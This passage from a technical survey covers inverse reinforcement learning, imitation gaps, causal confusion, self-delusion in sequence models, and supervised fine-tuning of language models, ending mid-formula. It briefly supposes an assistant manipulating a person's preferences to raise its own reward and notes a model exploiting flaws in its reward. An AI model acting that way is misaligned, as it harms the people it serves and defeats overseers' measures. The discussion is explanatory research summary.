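3. Two minus signs turn (p, R) into (−p, −R), so a sensible account of a person and its exact opposite are about equally simple.
4. A sensible account is much more complex than the empty one in step 2, because it has to describe her biases in detail.

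The proof covers the first three steps. It assumes the programming language can express operations such as "apply p to R" briefly. The result would be false in a contrived language that stored the true pair as the single symbol 0. The fourth step is a conjecture. Mindermann and Armstrong support it by citing an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, so a sensible account has to contain information that the behavior doesn't supply.

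The third step is weaker than it sounds, because pairs can count as comparable under the theorem even when their complexities differ by ten bits. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit difference makes one explanation about a thousand times as likely as another. If an anti-rational person takes a few more bits to describe than a rational one, the prior may favor the right sign. It would still favor the empty explanation over both if the conjecture is true.

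Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these can't come from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions. People seem to share many of them, since they often agree about one another's mistakes. When a man runs for a train, misses it and swears, onlookers assume that swearing expresses frustration and conclude that he wanted to catch the train.

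### Alice's deadline

Ordinary assumptions can also mislead a learner. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Finishing earlier is slightly better. A rational person would do the task on the first day if the reward exceeded the tedium, and otherwise never do it, but Alice does it on the last possible day.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain this. It shrinks values steeply over the first days of delay and more slowly after that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d, the work is worth −1 point to her, and a reward of 3 points arrives on day 10 no matter when she finishes. On day 8, working now is worth −1 + 3/3 = 0 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 3/3 = 0.5, so she waits. On day 9 she can't put it off any longer, and working is worth −1 + 3/2 = 0.5,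 so she does it.

Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian IRL on this problem with two models of Alice. One assumed that she was rational apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six days of procrastination, this model assigned a very high probability to her caring less about the task than about avoiding the work. When she finally did the work, the model explained the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate after nine days of data was almost the same as at the start. The other model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

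As with models of teaching, better predictions don't reliably lead to better inferences about goals. In another of their examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that infers she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly 99 percent of the time. A learner that infers her goal correctly but is slightly wrong about how she pursues it may predict less well, and an algorithm that selects for accuracy will then select the wrong goal.

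Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, sets aside practical obstacles by assuming unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants, and Christiano considers it wide open. A perfectly accurate model of her behavior only lets a machine imitate her. To do better than she does, the machine needs a model of her mistakes to determine which parts of her behavior to keep and which to drop.

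The aerobatic helicopter improved on its pilot because its designers treated his deviations from a single intended path as errors. If he had always leaned slightly left, though, that would have looked like part of the path. According to the Arbital essay, simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but are unlikely to work for designing a city or running a company.

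### How wrong can the model be?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in each of the three standard models of the expert still allow the learner to infer an acceptable reward. In their analysis, the learner has unlimited data but assumes a different model from the one the expert follows. The inferred reward passes the weaker of their two tests if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger if it ranks all policies in the same order.

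| Model the learner assumes | Errors it tolerates on the weaker test | Errors it tolerates on the stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | None | None (it can fail even when the model is right) |
| Boltzmann-rational expert | Any pattern of mistakes, as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

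The weaker test of the Boltzmann-rational model requires only that the expert choose the best action more often than any other in every state. Her serious mistakes don't have to be rarer than her minor ones. Alice fails this test on eight days out of nine.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even on the weaker test. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still lead to a nearly correct ranking of policies, but two years later they proved that this is not guaranteed. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them the opposite way). If the learner's discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount,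 however small, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed.

Potential shaping explains the result for discounting. In the two-room example, suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.91 when the expert's discount factor is 0.90. Consider an extra reward of 910 points for moving from A to B, −90 for every further step in B, and −1,000 for moving back. At 0.91 these gains and losses cancel exactly, so the learner can add them to its inferred reward without changing the behavior it predicts. At 0.90, the discounted penalties for staying in B total only 810, so moving there and staying yields a net gain of 100. If the expert prefers A by 1 point per step, the learner's reward can fit everything she did and still make B the better choice when someone plans with her true discount factor.

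Nothing would cause a learner that favors small rewards to add 910 points, so this is a worst case. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these failures if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

They also proved that, for the Boltzmann-rational model and any other model in which behavior changes smoothly with reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can make the inferred reward very wrong. For example, a person who picks A 50.1 percent of the time has the opposite preference from one who picks it 49.9 percent of the time, and a small sample can't distinguish them. The distance measure ignores how strong a preference is, though, and a person with such a weak preference loses almost nothing when a machine gets it backward. The results for the discount factor and the transition probabilities are more worrying, because the preferences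 involved can be strong.

### Inferring the mistakes too

Some researchers try to infer a person's mistakes and goals together. In 2015, Evans and colleagues did this with simulated people walking past vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and doughnut stores. Some were noisily rational, some gave in to the temptation of a nearby doughnut store without foreseeing it, and some foresaw the temptation and planned around it. Each type had two versions, one that knew which restaurants were open and one that was unsure. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the inference worked well because the learner had only these six kinds of planner to choose from, none of them anti-rational. Even so, some of the conclusions took the form "either her choices are very noisy or she doesn't foresee temptation".

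Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner from data instead of choosing it from a list. Mindermann and Armstrong describe an early draft of this work as a promising first try. The draft used a planner with many adjustable parameters, which started out noisily rational and then adapted to fit the behavior of a systematically irrational agent. It relied on the assumption that people are close to noisily rational and on training examples for the planner. The starting point matters because, by symmetry, a planner that started out anti-rational could fit the same behavior equally well and return the opposite reward.

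*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies joint inference to language models that play games over several rounds with a partner. It estimates a model's preferences, how precisely it chooses, how strongly it tends to repeat itself, how often it plans to the end of the game instead of one step ahead, and how often it lapses. Because these are estimated together, a run of identical choices can count as habit instead of preference. The researchers have to assume that their list covers the mistakes that matter and that they have described the game and the partner correctly.

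Economists face a similar problem in dynamic discrete choice, their counterpart of IRL, where they may know as little about a person's beliefs as about her preferences. For a problem with two states and two actions, Rawat and Rust count 11 unknowns in the rewards, beliefs and discount factor, but the policy provides only two independent numbers. The logarithm of her action probabilities is a reward that always fits, and AIRL can also end up with it. Like Mindermann and Armstrong's empty explanation, this reward just restates her behavior as her goal.

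Economists usually remove the extra unknowns with two assumptions:

- Under rational expectations, people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Researchers can then estimate those beliefs from what actually happened, but they can no longer find out whether someone was misinformed.
- An anchor action has a known reward in every state. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialized fiction by Lee and colleagues, who set the reward for quitting the series at zero. If the anchor is wrong, the model can still fit the behavior perfectly and return the wrong rewards.

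The discount factor usually must also be known. Rawat and Rust note that model-free methods also assume the expert's beliefs satisfy rational expectations, even though these methods learn from recorded transitions without estimating any probabilities. They also find relatively little work on whether poor choices come from false beliefs or from an inability to optimize.

Economists can account for Alice's kind of mistake if they know its size. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) studies people who give extra weight to the present. Under its model's assumptions, exactly one set of utilities fits the choices once researchers have determined that extra weight and the ordinary discount factor, so the inferred utilities depend on getting both numbers right.

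### Many imperfect experts

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modeling the mistakes at all. They suppose only that someone can state a limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy. A reward r remains a candidate if, for every demonstrator k,

(best possible value under r) − (value of demonstrator k under r) ≤ ε_k.

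Kim and colleagues scale the rewards and values so that this shortfall lies between 0 and 1. The demonstrator must be optimal if ε is 0, as in Ng and Russell's original condition, while at 1 every reward fits the demonstration, which therefore rules none out. Each additional demonstrator can shrink the set of candidate rewards but not enlarge it.

They proved that the surviving rewards can be nearly right in two situations. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and the limits are tight. In the second, no demonstrator needs to be good, but together they must cover enough of the task that every badly wrong reward would break at least one demonstrator's limit.

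The experiments used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where a traveler had to know the right action at each entrance. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and the twentieth knew them all. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy when both were scored under the inferred reward, so lower is better.

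| Demonstrators | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Kim and colleagues | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Kim and colleagues | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy hardly improved in the second version because it gives higher rewards to whatever the demonstrators do most often, and at any given portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators didn't know the right action.

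A small language model showed a similar pattern on arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The researchers measured how often the learned scores ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one. Scores from Kim and colleagues' method ranked the correct answer higher 64 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 percent with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32 percent, which is worse than guessing.

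These results depend on the limits. Setting a tight limit rules out the anti-rational explanation by assuming that the expert is nearly rational, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. Knowing that a demonstrator is within 0.1 of the best already requires knowing a good deal about the objective. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data, though this requires an independent measure of performance. To choose among the remaining rewards, they also use a baseline policy that they know or assume to be much worse than the demonstrators.

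### An expert who has not made up her mind

All these methods assume that the expert has a settled objective, even if she pursues it badly, and the assistance game also assumes that she knows what it is. The Arbital essay suggests that she may have none, and that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question of what a person is really optimizing wasn't well defined than to answer it.

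A learner that assumes the expert has already made up her mind may stop asking too soon. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to find her a new job. The assistant thinks she is equally likely to care only about pay or to want a balance of pay and free time. It assumes that she knows which she wants and that each of her answers has a separate 5 percent chance of being wrong. She says she wants the best pay, and says so again when asked if she is sure. The assistant now puts the odds at 361 to 1 that she cares only about pay. If a wrong choice would lose her 100 points, another question can save her at most 0.28 points on average. If each question loses her 1 point, then under these assumptions the assistant should stop asking and accept the best-paid job it can find.

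But she may never have imagined a job that takes up every weekend in a town where she knows nobody. "The best pay" was a fair summary of her preferences among the ordinary jobs she had in mind. Her second answer added little, because she was still thinking of the same jobs. An assistant that treated her answers as a rough guide would describe some unusual jobs and ask how she felt about them. Treating them this way hardly matters for a narrow task, where her answers cover most of the cases that come up, but it matters much more when a powerful machine pursues her answer far beyond those cases.

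One reply is that the assistant just needs a richer model of her. The unknown θ could stand for the judgments she would reach after thinking through enough cases, instead of something she can already report. Her general statements about pay would then be weak evidence about the weekend job. If the assistant sees a 30 percent chance that she would reject that job once she pictured it, asking her could save 30 points on average, far more than the points lost by asking.

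The reply solves the problem of stopping too soon and needs no new mathematics, but it leaves open which judgments count. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values. In another study, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. If the woman would turn the job down if she heard about the weekends first but accept it if she heard about the salary first, θ has no definite value until someone decides how she should deliberate. Her behavior can't settle that, so the designer has to add another normative assumption.

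The assistant's questions would also help form the preferences it is trying to satisfy. If its reward depends on what she ends up wanting, it could earn a high reward by steering her toward wanting something easy to provide. Mindermann and Armstrong suggest that one sign of manipulation is a machine pushing a person into situations where their choices serve their own reward very badly. Applying this test requires knowing her reward, and she hasn't settled on one yet.

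## A search for a hidden goal: when the expert sees more than the learner

An expert with a settled objective and perfect skill can still be a bad model to copy if she acts on facts the learner can't see. Roboticists often create this situation on purpose by training a robot that has only a camera to imitate a program that has a complete map. The program, called a privileged expert, can compute the shortest path from anywhere and so label any number of training examples.

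### The lighthouse

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a line of cells. The learner starts in the middle, and the goal is at the left or right end with equal probability. The expert sees the whole line and always walks toward the goal. The learner sees only nearby cells but remembers what it has seen. It trains equally on all positions and past paths, and is shown the expert's direction for each.

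Let the ends be 10 cells from the start, and let the learner see one cell in each direction. Until an end comes into view, the expert's direction is left in half of the training examples and right in the other half, and nothing the learner can see distinguishes them. If the clone goes right with probability p, its average logarithmic loss is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = ½. The best possible clone therefore flips a coin at every step.

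A walk decided by fair coin flips takes d² steps on average to get d cells from its start. An end comes into view 9 cells from the start, so the clone takes 81 steps on average to see one. A learner that picks a direction and sticks to it takes 9. Both then take another 10 steps on average, because the goal is equally likely to be 1 or 19 steps away. The totals are 91 steps for the clone, 19 for the learner that sticks to one direction, and 10 for the expert.

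Weihs and colleagues proved that this averaging happens for any observation. The ideal clone's policy is the average of the expert's policies over all the states that look the same to the learner. They call the resulting difference between the clone and the expert the imitation gap. More demonstrations make the average more precise but don't close the gap. Unlike compounding errors, the gap doesn't depend on the clone drifting into unfamiliar states.

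Copying the expert's average behavior can also lead to poor results. In another of their examples, the learner faces four doors. One needs a ten-digit code, which never changes, and always has 1 point behind it. The other three need no code. One of them has 2 points behind it and two have −2, and their order changes every time. The expert knows where the 2 points are and goes straight there. A clone opens one of these three doors at random and averages −0.67 points. A learner that can't tell the three apart would do best to choose the door with the code, but the expert never picks it.

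### Why the expert never demonstrates searching

A good searcher in the lighthouse problem walks to one end and turns around if the goal isn't there. No demonstration contains that turn, because an expert who can see the goal never goes the wrong way.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick fruit by watching people, who judge ripeness partly by touch. If the robot has no sense of touch and is unsure whether a fruit is ripe, it should turn the fruit around and look at it from all sides. People don't demonstrate this because they can feel the fruit and don't need to.

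The main example has two doors, with gold worth 10 points behind one and a tiger that deducts 100 behind the other. The learner can listen for the tiger first, which deducts 1 point. The expert knows where the tiger is and never listens. A learner that clones the expert doesn't listen either, so it opens a door at random and averages −45 points, ignoring discounting. If listening always reveals the right door, a learner that listens once gets 9.

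Inferring the expert's objective helps only partly. A learner that knows the expert wants gold and fears tigers still needs to know how many points listening deducts before it can plan its own search, and the demonstrations don't show this.

### Causal confusion: when more input makes the copy worse

A clone can also fail because it has too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light and the brake go together almost perfectly, so a network can predict braking from the light and ignore pedestrians. When the network drives, it doesn't brake because the light that it relies on comes on only after braking. Trained with the dashboard covered, the same network learns to respond to pedestrians.

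Unlike in the lighthouse problem, where the learner lacks a fact that the expert uses, the learner here has all the information it needs. It also sees the brake light, which is an effect of the expert's braking, and mistakes it for a cause. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the mistake, because the light predicts braking just as well in new recordings of the expert.

De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in which one network received the car's recent path and another did not. The network that received the path predicted the expert's actions better on new recordings. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions as the other network, though the collision counts varied widely. De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in the video game Pong by printing the previous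 action in a corner of the screen.

Their remedy treats each part of the input as either a cause of the expert's action or irrelevant. With n parts, there are 2ⁿ possible explanations. They train a single network to act under any of them by hiding random parts of the input. Then they either ask the expert what to do in the states where the explanations disagree most, or try out the resulting policies and compare their rewards. The first option took far fewer questions than DAgger, but both options need information beyond the recordings.

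*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs only recordings because it targets a single misleading input, the previous action. Causal confusion is still a hazard, according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026). Each known form has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another form. DAgger is a more general remedy, but it requires much more labeling by the expert.

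### Self-delusion: when a model treats its own guess as the expert's

A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts each item from everything before it, including the model's own earlier output. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this goes wrong when the expert in the training data had private information.

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and opens the box with the prize. A model trained on records of her choices, but not told where the prize was, correctly gives each box a probability of one half. Given that she opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. But if the model itself picks box 1 at random and treats this choice like one of hers, it again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is still one half.

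The error comes from one factor in Bayes' theorem. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. When the expert acts, the right update is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor, P(a | θ), is the probability that an informed expert would have taken this action. When the model acts without knowing θ, its action says nothing about θ and this factor must go:

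P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a) marks an action that the model chose itself. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a model can learn only from the effects of its actions, not from the actions themselves. To apply this rule, a designer has to know which hidden facts influenced the expert. A model can also learn the right behavior if, while it acts, the expert labels each step with what she would have done.

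The lighthouse problem shows that self-delusion and the imitation gap are different. Suppose the clone trains on the expert's own walks and remembers its past steps. An expert who has gone right once always goes right again, so the clone takes a random first step and continues in that direction. It sees an end after 9 steps, as fast as the sensible searcher. But half the time the goal is at the other end, and because the expert never walks away from the goal, the clone's training doesn't determine what it does next. If the designer removes the delusion, the clone stops treating its past steps as evidence of where the goal is. It goes back to choosing each step at random, and takes 81 steps on average to see an end. Its probabilities are now right, but it still doesn't search, because it only mixes the moves of experts who know where the goal is.

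### Memory and practice

Even so, a learner with the right probabilities may eventually catch up with the expert. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) worked out when this happens. Their test problem has five levers, one of which is correct for the whole run. The expert knows which one but sometimes pulls another by mistake. After each pull, the learner sees a plus or a minus, which is sometimes wrong.

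Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90 percent of the time and each of the others 2.5 percent of the time, and the feedback is right 90 percent of the time. A clone starts with a wrong lever and sees a minus. The minus should divide the odds that this lever is correct, relative to any one of the others, by 9. But the clone also counts its own pull as the expert's, which multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.025 = 36. The odds therefore go up by a factor of 4, so each failure makes the clone more likely to repeat the mistake.

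Swamy and colleagues call this latching. In some of their runs, the clone was still pulling its first lever after 2,000 steps and was right only a fifth of the time, no better than chance. A less reliable expert can help the clone. If she were right only half the time, the same failure would multiply the odds by 4/9, and the clone would eventually switch. Learners that didn't treat their own pulls as evidence matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

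They proved that a learner's average loss per step, compared with the expert, shrinks to zero as the run gets longer under these conditions:

- The learner's history eventually reveals what it needs to know about the hidden fact, which stays the same throughout the run.
- Early mistakes can be put right.
- The learner can represent a policy that eventually matches the expert.
- It trains by acting, as in DAgger or GAIL.

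Plain cloning has no such guarantee, even with memory. In an experiment with a simulated running robot, the expert knew the target speed and the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow. Giving the learner a memory of its last five steps made cloning worse, but the same memory eventually helped DAgger predict the expert's actions better. Swamy and colleagues think this helps explain why privileged experts have taught robots to walk and drive when the learners could practice.

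The guarantee covers only the long-run average. If the lighthouse task continued indefinitely after the learner found the goal, the 81 extra steps would eventually have almost no effect on that average. The guarantee doesn't help in the tiger task, because opening the tiger's door ends the run.

### Supplying what the demonstrations leave out

To search well from the start, the learner needs information that the demonstrations don't contain. The most direct source is the true reward. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, imitates the expert where imitation is possible and learns from reward elsewhere. It trains an extra copy by imitation alone and measures the distance d between that copy's prediction and the expert's action. In each state, the main learner minimizes

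w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reward loss), with w = exp(−αd).

In the middle of the lighthouse line, the copy gives each direction a 50 percent probability, so d is log 2. With α = 4, imitation gets a weight of 1/16. Once an end is in view, the copy predicts the expert perfectly and imitation gets the full weight.

The table compares ADVISOR with other training methods on the four doors and on two tasks in simulated homes.

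| Training | Four doors, average points | Reaching a given location | Finding a given type of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0 | 79.0% | 31.6% |
| Imitation only | −0.59 | 76.7% | 13.6% |
| Both, without adaptive weights | −0.17 | 78.2% | 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 1.00 | 88.2% | 29.9% |

With three possible values for each digit, the door has 59,049 possible codes, so the learner is unlikely to have found the right one by chance. It most likely learned to avoid the other doors from the reward, and learned the code from the expert's labels once it had started entering digits. Imitating first and switching to reward later works badly here because the learner has to unlearn opening the other doors. In the object search, ADVISOR finished slightly behind reward alone but learned faster. After a tenth of the training, it succeeded 22.7 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for reward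 alone.

Vuorio and colleagues' method needs no reward signal. It uses Bayesian IRL to infer both what the expert wants and which hidden situation she was in. The designer supplies a probability distribution over the penalty for exploring. The learner then computes the policy that does best on average over its remaining uncertainty.

The designer's estimate can be rough. In the tiger problem with perfect hearing, listening first is better than guessing as long as the penalty for listening is less than 55 points. But if the estimate penalizes exploring far too heavily, the learner opens a door at random, and if it rates exploring as highly as finding gold, the learner listens forever. The experiments also gave the learner a lot of help, including a list of the states where it could explore and an exact formula for updating its probabilities about the hidden fact.

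A designer can also state a rule that the learner must follow. Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, tested this in a small maze with traps. The learner could see only the walls next to it, so six of the cells looked identical.

An expert that always knew its position scored 48.22, less than 1 percent above the 47.83 scored by an expert with the learner's limited view. But without a rule, a learner with no memory scored 57 percent lower when it learned from the fully informed expert than when it learned from the limited one. A learner with a small memory scored 18 percent lower. Since lacking the information did little harm in itself, nearly all of this loss came from imitating behavior that relied on the missing information.

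Djeumou and colleagues then required the learner to avoid the traps with at least 90 percent probability. With this rule, the informed expert's extra knowledge made almost no difference to the learner's score. The method assumes that the learner knows exactly how the maze works and what it would see in each cell. Someone also has to know what rule to write, which is easy for traps in a maze but much harder for a task like picking fruit.

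### Choosing an expert who knows less

When the expert is a program, the designer can limit it to seeing only what the learner sees. In a two-dimensional version of the lighthouse problem, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the expert could see. Clones were nearly optimal when the expert saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly farther.

Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, found the same effect in a simulated clinic. About 100 patients call for appointments with four physicians, and the clinic has to accept or reject each request immediately. Urgent patients tend to call late. The penalty is 200 for rejecting an urgent patient, 50 for rejecting anyone else, and smaller for assigning a patient to a physician they didn't prefer.

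The researchers compared three optimization programs as experts. One was given every future call, one planned for a single forecast, and one planned for 30 randomly generated versions of the rest of the day. The table shows average total penalties, so lower is better.

| Expert | Expert's own penalty | Clone | Clone trained with DAgger | Urgent patients the plain clone rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
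| Knows all future calls | 1,299 | 2,137 | 1,957 | 15.0% |
| Plans for one forecast | – | 1,962 | 1,943 | 11.4% |
| Plans for 30 possible futures | 1,647 | 1,679 | 1,674 | 6.0% |

The clone of the best expert performed worst, though it still easily beat a simple rule that gave patients their preferred physician whenever possible (3,380). An expert that knows the future can keep exactly as many places free as urgent patients will need. Its clone sees the same half-full schedule followed by many different afternoons, so it learns an average response. The expert that plans for 30 possible futures has to keep some places free in case urgent patients call, and its clone can copy this because the decision depends only on information the clone also has.

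DAgger reduced the penalty by 8.5 percent for the clone of the all-knowing expert and by less than 1 percent for the others. It collected the expert's advice in a wider range of situations, but the expert still based that advice on knowing who would call.

Human experts can't forget what they know as easily as programs can, and the same mismatch arises when people write answers for a language model to copy. Planning under uncertainty also takes programs more computing. Plain cloning took about 24 hours of training with the expert that planned for 30 futures and half an hour with the all-knowing one. Planning for five futures was a good compromise, taking about four hours and giving a penalty of 1,758.

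## Language models trained on human-written answers

A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After training on a huge amount of text, it can continue almost any document, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this with further training on example answers, traditionally written by people. Like the clinic's all-knowing program, these writers have information that the learner lacks.

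### Writing an answer as a demonstration

SFT is behavior cloning. The state is the question plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, which is added to the end of the text, and the expert is the person who wrote the answer. Training raises the model's probability for each token the writer chose. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36 and the loss is log(1/0.36), or about 1.02. Foster and colleagues analyzed this logarithmic loss. Pretraining on ordinary text works the same way. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) points out that most language model training is therefore imitation.

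The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, and used their answers to about 13,000 prompts as the demonstrations. Some of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the labelers wrote others.

The labelers, who served as the experts, had to guess the objective behind each customer's prompt, and they skipped requests that were too unclear. They also didn't always agree on what a good answer was. When two of them compared the same pair of answers, they preferred the same one about 73 percent of the time.

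Ouyang and colleagues also found that the model that best predicted the labelers' answers wasn't the one whose answers people preferred. After one pass through the data, the model was already getting worse at predicting human answers it hadn't seen. But people preferred the answers of models trained for longer, so the researchers made 16 passes.

### Copying confidence without knowledge

Suppose the training data contains thousands of questions like "When did this village get its railway station?" Each writer knows the year, or looks it up, and states it without hedging. The model has only a rough idea of when small railways were built, so its guess for a given village is right perhaps 5 percent of the time. Since no writer says "I don't know", the model imitates them best by naming a plausible year in the same confident tone.

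Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) sets out the general argument. Let h be something the writer knew and the model doesn't. The clone gives an answer a the probability

P(a) = Σ P(a | h) P(h),

where the sum runs over everything h could be. Drawing an answer from this distribution is equivalent to guessing h and then behaving as if the guess were an observed fact. The clone in the lighthouse problem averaged over the expert's knowledge in the same way, but anyone could see it wandering back and forth. A made-up year looks just like a correct one.

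The opposite mismatch, in which the model is more capable than the writer, is also possible. A writer who is bad at mental arithmetic often uses a calculator, and a model trained to imitate that writer will use one just as often, even if it calculates well without one. Gao considers this mismatch less dangerous, though it can hide how much a model knows.

Reinforcement learning can discourage guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, the model should answer only when it has more than a 50 percent chance of being right. This requires a reward that distinguishes true answers from false ones, and Gao warns that a model may exploit any flaw in the reward.

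### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the related suspicion that training a model to state facts it hasn't learned teaches it to make things up. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions such as where a place is located.

To find out which facts the model already knew, the researchers first asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They used these answers to sort the facts into four groups. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size and tested it on questions about other facts. They stopped training either when accuracy on validation questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, or after 50 passes,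 by which time the model had memorized all of it.

| Facts in the training data | Model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of all facts | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always correct | 24% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes correct | 23% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers ever correct | 17% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
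| Unknown | Never correct | 36% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy fell as it learned them. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, it answered 56 percent of the highly known test questions correctly, compared with 96 percent when training stopped early.

For datasets that mixed known and unknown facts, a simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

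accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k and u are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, as fractions of the dataset. In a half-and-half dataset, learning all the unknown facts should therefore lower accuracy by about 4 points. The measured fall was from 43.0 percent with early stopping to 38.8 percent after 50 passes. The harm also spread to kinds of questions that the training data didn't contain.

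Stopping early avoids most of this damage, but the model still answers every question, even when it is wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore replaced the unknown answers in the half-and-half dataset with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 59 percent of the test questions and got 62 percent of those right. Its wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22 percent of all questions, and its correct answers fell from 43 to 36 percent. This addresses the mismatch Gao described, because the training answers now depend on what the model knows instead of what the writer knows. But it requires testing the model on every fact first, which took 170 attempts per question.

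The experiment used one model and very short answers. Gekhman and colleagues report that Ren and colleagues got similar results in 2024 with multiple-choice questions, and that the developers of Llama 3 chose fine-tuning examples to match what their model had learned in pretraining. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings that help explain the harm. Kang and colleagues found that when a model gets an unfamiliar question, it imitates the answers it learned for unfamiliar training questions, which would also explain why "I don't know" carries over so well. Sun and colleagues found that after a model learns a new fact, it is more likely to answer with the names in that fact, even where they are irrelevant.

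Later work qualifies the claim that models struggle to learn facts through fine-tuning. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model directly on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training data ended. The model then answered only 9 percent of test questions fully correctly. They also generated questions and answers about the articles, totaling about five times as much text, and SFT on these raised the figure to 80 percent. So a model can learn new facts through SFT, at least when the training data covers them thoroughly. These scores don't show whether the model became less reliable about old facts.

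### Judging answers instead of writing them

Human-written answers were only the first stage of InstructGPT. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers that models had written, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices under the Boltzmann-rational model. They then trained the SFT model by reinforcement learning on 31,000 more prompts, with no human labels, to maximize

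r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)),

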